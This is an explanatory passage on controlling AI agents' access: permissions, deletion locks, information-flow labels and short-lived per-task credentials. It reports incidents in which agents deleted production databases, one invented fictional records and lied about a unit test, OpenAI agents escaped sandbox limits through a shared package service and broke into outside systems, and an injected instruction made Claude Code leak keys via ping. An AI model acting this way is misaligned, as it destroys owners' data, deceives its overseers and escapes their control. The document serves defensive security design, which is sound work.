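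techyes.pages.dev's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* (2026) advises caution because part of this account comes from the agent's own explanation. It also reports that the company eventually recovered the data. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane emphasized Railway's design more than the model's decision.

Both incidents support the principle of least privilege, but the PocketOS incident also shows how the principle fails in practice. The company believed its token was for managing domains, so it had no reason to remove a permission it didn't know the token had.

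### What each control would have caught

The two kinds of damage at Replit, the deletion and the invented people, call for different controls:

| Control | The deletion | The invented people |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality label | No effect, since no data went to anyone | No effect |
| Integrity label on what the agent has read | Probably no effect, since it was working from Lemkin's own requests and data | Probably no effect |
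| Data contract | Could reject an empty table, if the check came before the deletion took effect | Could accept them, if the fields looked right |
| Provenance record | Would help an investigator afterwards | Would show that the agent wrote them |
| Derivation rule | No effect | Blocks them |
| Deletion lock | Blocks it | No effect |
| No write access to production | Blocks it | Keeps them out of live data only |

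Biba's write rule could have stopped the deletion if SaaStr had labeled the database high-integrity and the agent low-integrity. But labeling the agent low-integrity is a decision about what the agent may do, so this label is very close to a permission.

The derivation rule would work like Data Flow Control's grounding rule for expenses. It would allow a person's record into the executives table only if it came from a list that SaaStr had imported, so it would reject the 4,000 fictional people the model generated. The rule should apply only to the production database, because programmers often need fictional people for testing. Replit lets some users copy development data into production when they first publish, and warns that the data may include test accounts and sample records. That step would be a good place to run the check.

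Neither the derivation rule nor a permission covers what the agent tells its user. Lemkin complained that the agent had also lied about a unit test, an automatic check on a small piece of code. He could have caught this with an attestation from the program that ran the test, provided the agent couldn't write or alter the attestation.

### Is a deletion lock a permission?

A deletion lock stops every account from deleting a data artifact until a set date or until an authorised person lifts it. It is a rule on data, yet it can be rewritten as a list of permissions:

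- **Permission:** account s may not delete d.
- **Lock:** for every account s, s may not delete d before time t.

Removing the right to delete from every account would protect a company's data as well as a lock on the data itself, unless the company overlooked an account. Permissions could have prevented the PocketOS deletion only if someone had known what the domain token could do. A lock on the production volume would have blocked the deletion regardless of which token was used.

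The lock also has to cover the level at which the deletion happens. Locking the rows inside PocketOS's database would not have stopped the deletion, because the database software enforces row locks and the agent deleted the storage underneath. Somebody must also be able to lift the lock, and if the agent's account can do so, the lock offers little protection. The lock therefore still depends on one agent permission, but that permission is easier to guard than the right to delete on every account.

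A lock against deletion can be a problem if the law requires a company to erase a customer's data before the lock expires. The lock also doesn't prevent an agent from overwriting real entries with fake ones, unless the system keeps the old versions.

A gentler rule is to delay permanent deletion. When someone removes a whole production database, Replit disables access immediately but can still restore it within seven days. This protects against mistakes by any account, including the owner's, without blocking legitimate work. It doesn't cover rows deleted from a database that still exists. To recover those, users need the kind of rollback that recovered Lemkin's data.

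### Why start with the agent?

A limit on an agent's access blocks a forbidden action whether it results from an attack, an error or a goal of the model's own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce the rules outside it. Replit removed its agent's write access without needing to establish whether the agent had "panicked".

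Permissions also cover actions that involve no labelled data. An agent that rents a thousand computers by mistake may read nothing confidential and send nothing to anyone, so an information-flow rule has nothing to check. A spending limit would stop it, but the limit has to apply to the whole task. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and passes the job to two others, each allowed to buy one. Both obey their limits, but together they buy two. To prevent this, software must reserve the single purchase for one agent before either orders. If a request times out, the reservation has to stay in place until someone finds out whether the order went through.

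An organisation can also withdraw a permission. Lemkin's agent misbehaved over several days, which would have been ample time to cut off its access. PocketOS would have had only nine seconds, which is too short. Zhou and Zhang point out that revocation blocks future reads but doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and it can't recall information that has reached a recipient. For data the agent has already stored, the organisation needs rules on the data that control its later use.

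The last advantage is accountability. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated and be open to challenge afterwards. It finds that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions. Neither a label on a deleted table nor a shared token found in a file can identify who authorised the deletion, but a credential can if it belongs to one agent working on one task for one person.

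Someone still has to choose the permissions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to decide what data a hypothetical assistant could share, and found that they often allowed too much or too little. Their software predicted people's decisions with 85.1% accuracy. It could spare users many permission prompts when an agent books flights, but about one prediction in seven would be wrong, which is far too many when an agent can delete a database.

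### A credential that lasts ten minutes

Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a 2026 design published by Cloudflare, proposes to issue each agent a new credential for each task. The example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night and posts a summary for the finance team:

1. An administrator has written a template for this task. It allows the agent to fetch the report, read the two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post to one channel.
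2. When the task starts, software keeps only those permissions that the person or service behind it also holds and that the data's owners allow. The result is a ceiling that lasts ten minutes.
3. The agent's software receives a credential for that ceiling, tied to a secret key. The model sees neither, and a stolen credential is useless without the key.
4. The agent fetches the report, which the policy classifies as protected. Before the model can read it, the software removes access to the processor and its support desk.
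5. One ledger contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and both its own software and the network refuse.
6. The agent posts its summary through a fixed form that accepts a status and totals but no free text.

Silverlock calls the fourth step the Trust Ratchet because permissions can only shrink during a task. If C is the current set of permissions and R(ℓ) is the set allowed after reading data with label ℓ, then reading such data changes the permissions to

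C ∩ R(ℓ).

The design therefore starts from the agent but relies on a label for its most distinctive protection. Without the ratchet, the support desk would have stayed open, because the template allowed it. The Chinese Wall policy also bases access on what the reader has already seen.

This arrangement would have stopped both deletions if it had covered every route to the data. Templates for building an app or running a job in staging wouldn't normally include deleting production data, and the system denies anything the template doesn't name. The token that PocketOS left in a file would have expired long before the agent found it. But Railway, which accepts the tokens, would have had to support such credentials, or the agent's network would have had to block direct requests to Railway.

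Cloudflare sells the kind of network services the design needs. Silverlock presents an architecture but no test results. The nightly comparison is also an easy case, because an administrator can list its steps in advance. Lemkin was inventing his app as he went, so a template for that work would have needed frequent changes. Silverlock would require a newly authorised task for each extension, which is safe but could bring back the stream of approval requests that the design is meant to avoid.

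Agents that serve several people are harder still. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an agent in their shared channel could answer Bob using figures it read for Alice. Silverlock says the model doesn't solve this, and suggests labelling each item in the agent's context with the authority the agent used to obtain it.

### Thirty permissions and two hundred routes

Even well-chosen permissions allow harmful combinations. Suppose an office assistant may read 20 sources and write to 10 destinations. Those 30 permissions open 20 × 10 = 200 routes from a source to a destination. The company wants to forbid one of them, from the payroll file to a supplier. If it removes the assistant's access to the payroll file, it loses all 10 routes from that file, including the one that sends an employee her payslip. If it removes the assistant's permission to write to the supplier, it loses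 all 20 routes to that supplier. An information-flow rule can forbid the one route and leave both permissions in place.

In practice, label creep would make such a rule block more than that one route. If the assistant had already read the payroll file, for example, the rule would also block an email to the supplier about a delivery date.

Choosing a better plan can remove some of these combinations. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to prepare a report, one on the company's own machines and one that sends the records to an outside service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, so trimming its permissions doesn't help, but the first plan never discloses the records. They propose that the agent look for a plan π whose required permissions A(π) fit within the existing grant G:

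A(π) ⊆ G.

This works when a less intrusive plan exists, but an assistant that has to answer both Alice and the supplier needs both permissions under any plan.

The company could also give the payroll file to one agent and the supplier's address to another. That works only if the agents can't exchange information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a shared service for downloading software packages. They used the same service to get around limits on internet access, then broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. Each agent had legitimate access to the package service, and nobody had restricted what could pass through it.

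The paper concludes from a study of eleven real attacks on agents that developers should add information-flow labels on top of least privilege. It classifies all eleven as failures of information flow, and at least six as failures of least privilege too. The study is good evidence that permissions alone don't prevent theft by outsiders. It can't show which control matters more overall, because the sample contains no accidents like those at Replit and PocketOS, where labels would have helped little.

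Surapani and colleagues also want software to apply both kinds of rule at each tool call, checking who delegated the authority for the action and whether the content that prompted it was allowed to do so. They list limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions among the main unsolved problems.

One of the eleven attacks shows how closely the two controls depend on each other. A hidden instruction in a code file made the coding agent Claude Code read secret keys and send them out inside a network lookup. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data, but its developers had exempted "ping", which tests whether another computer is reachable, because they considered it harmless. Ping first looks up the other computer's address, and the attacker had put the keys in that address. If ping had required approval, the user would have had a chance to stop the leak.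 A label on the keys could have stopped it without a person, but only if the software checked labels before running any command that can reach the network, including ping.
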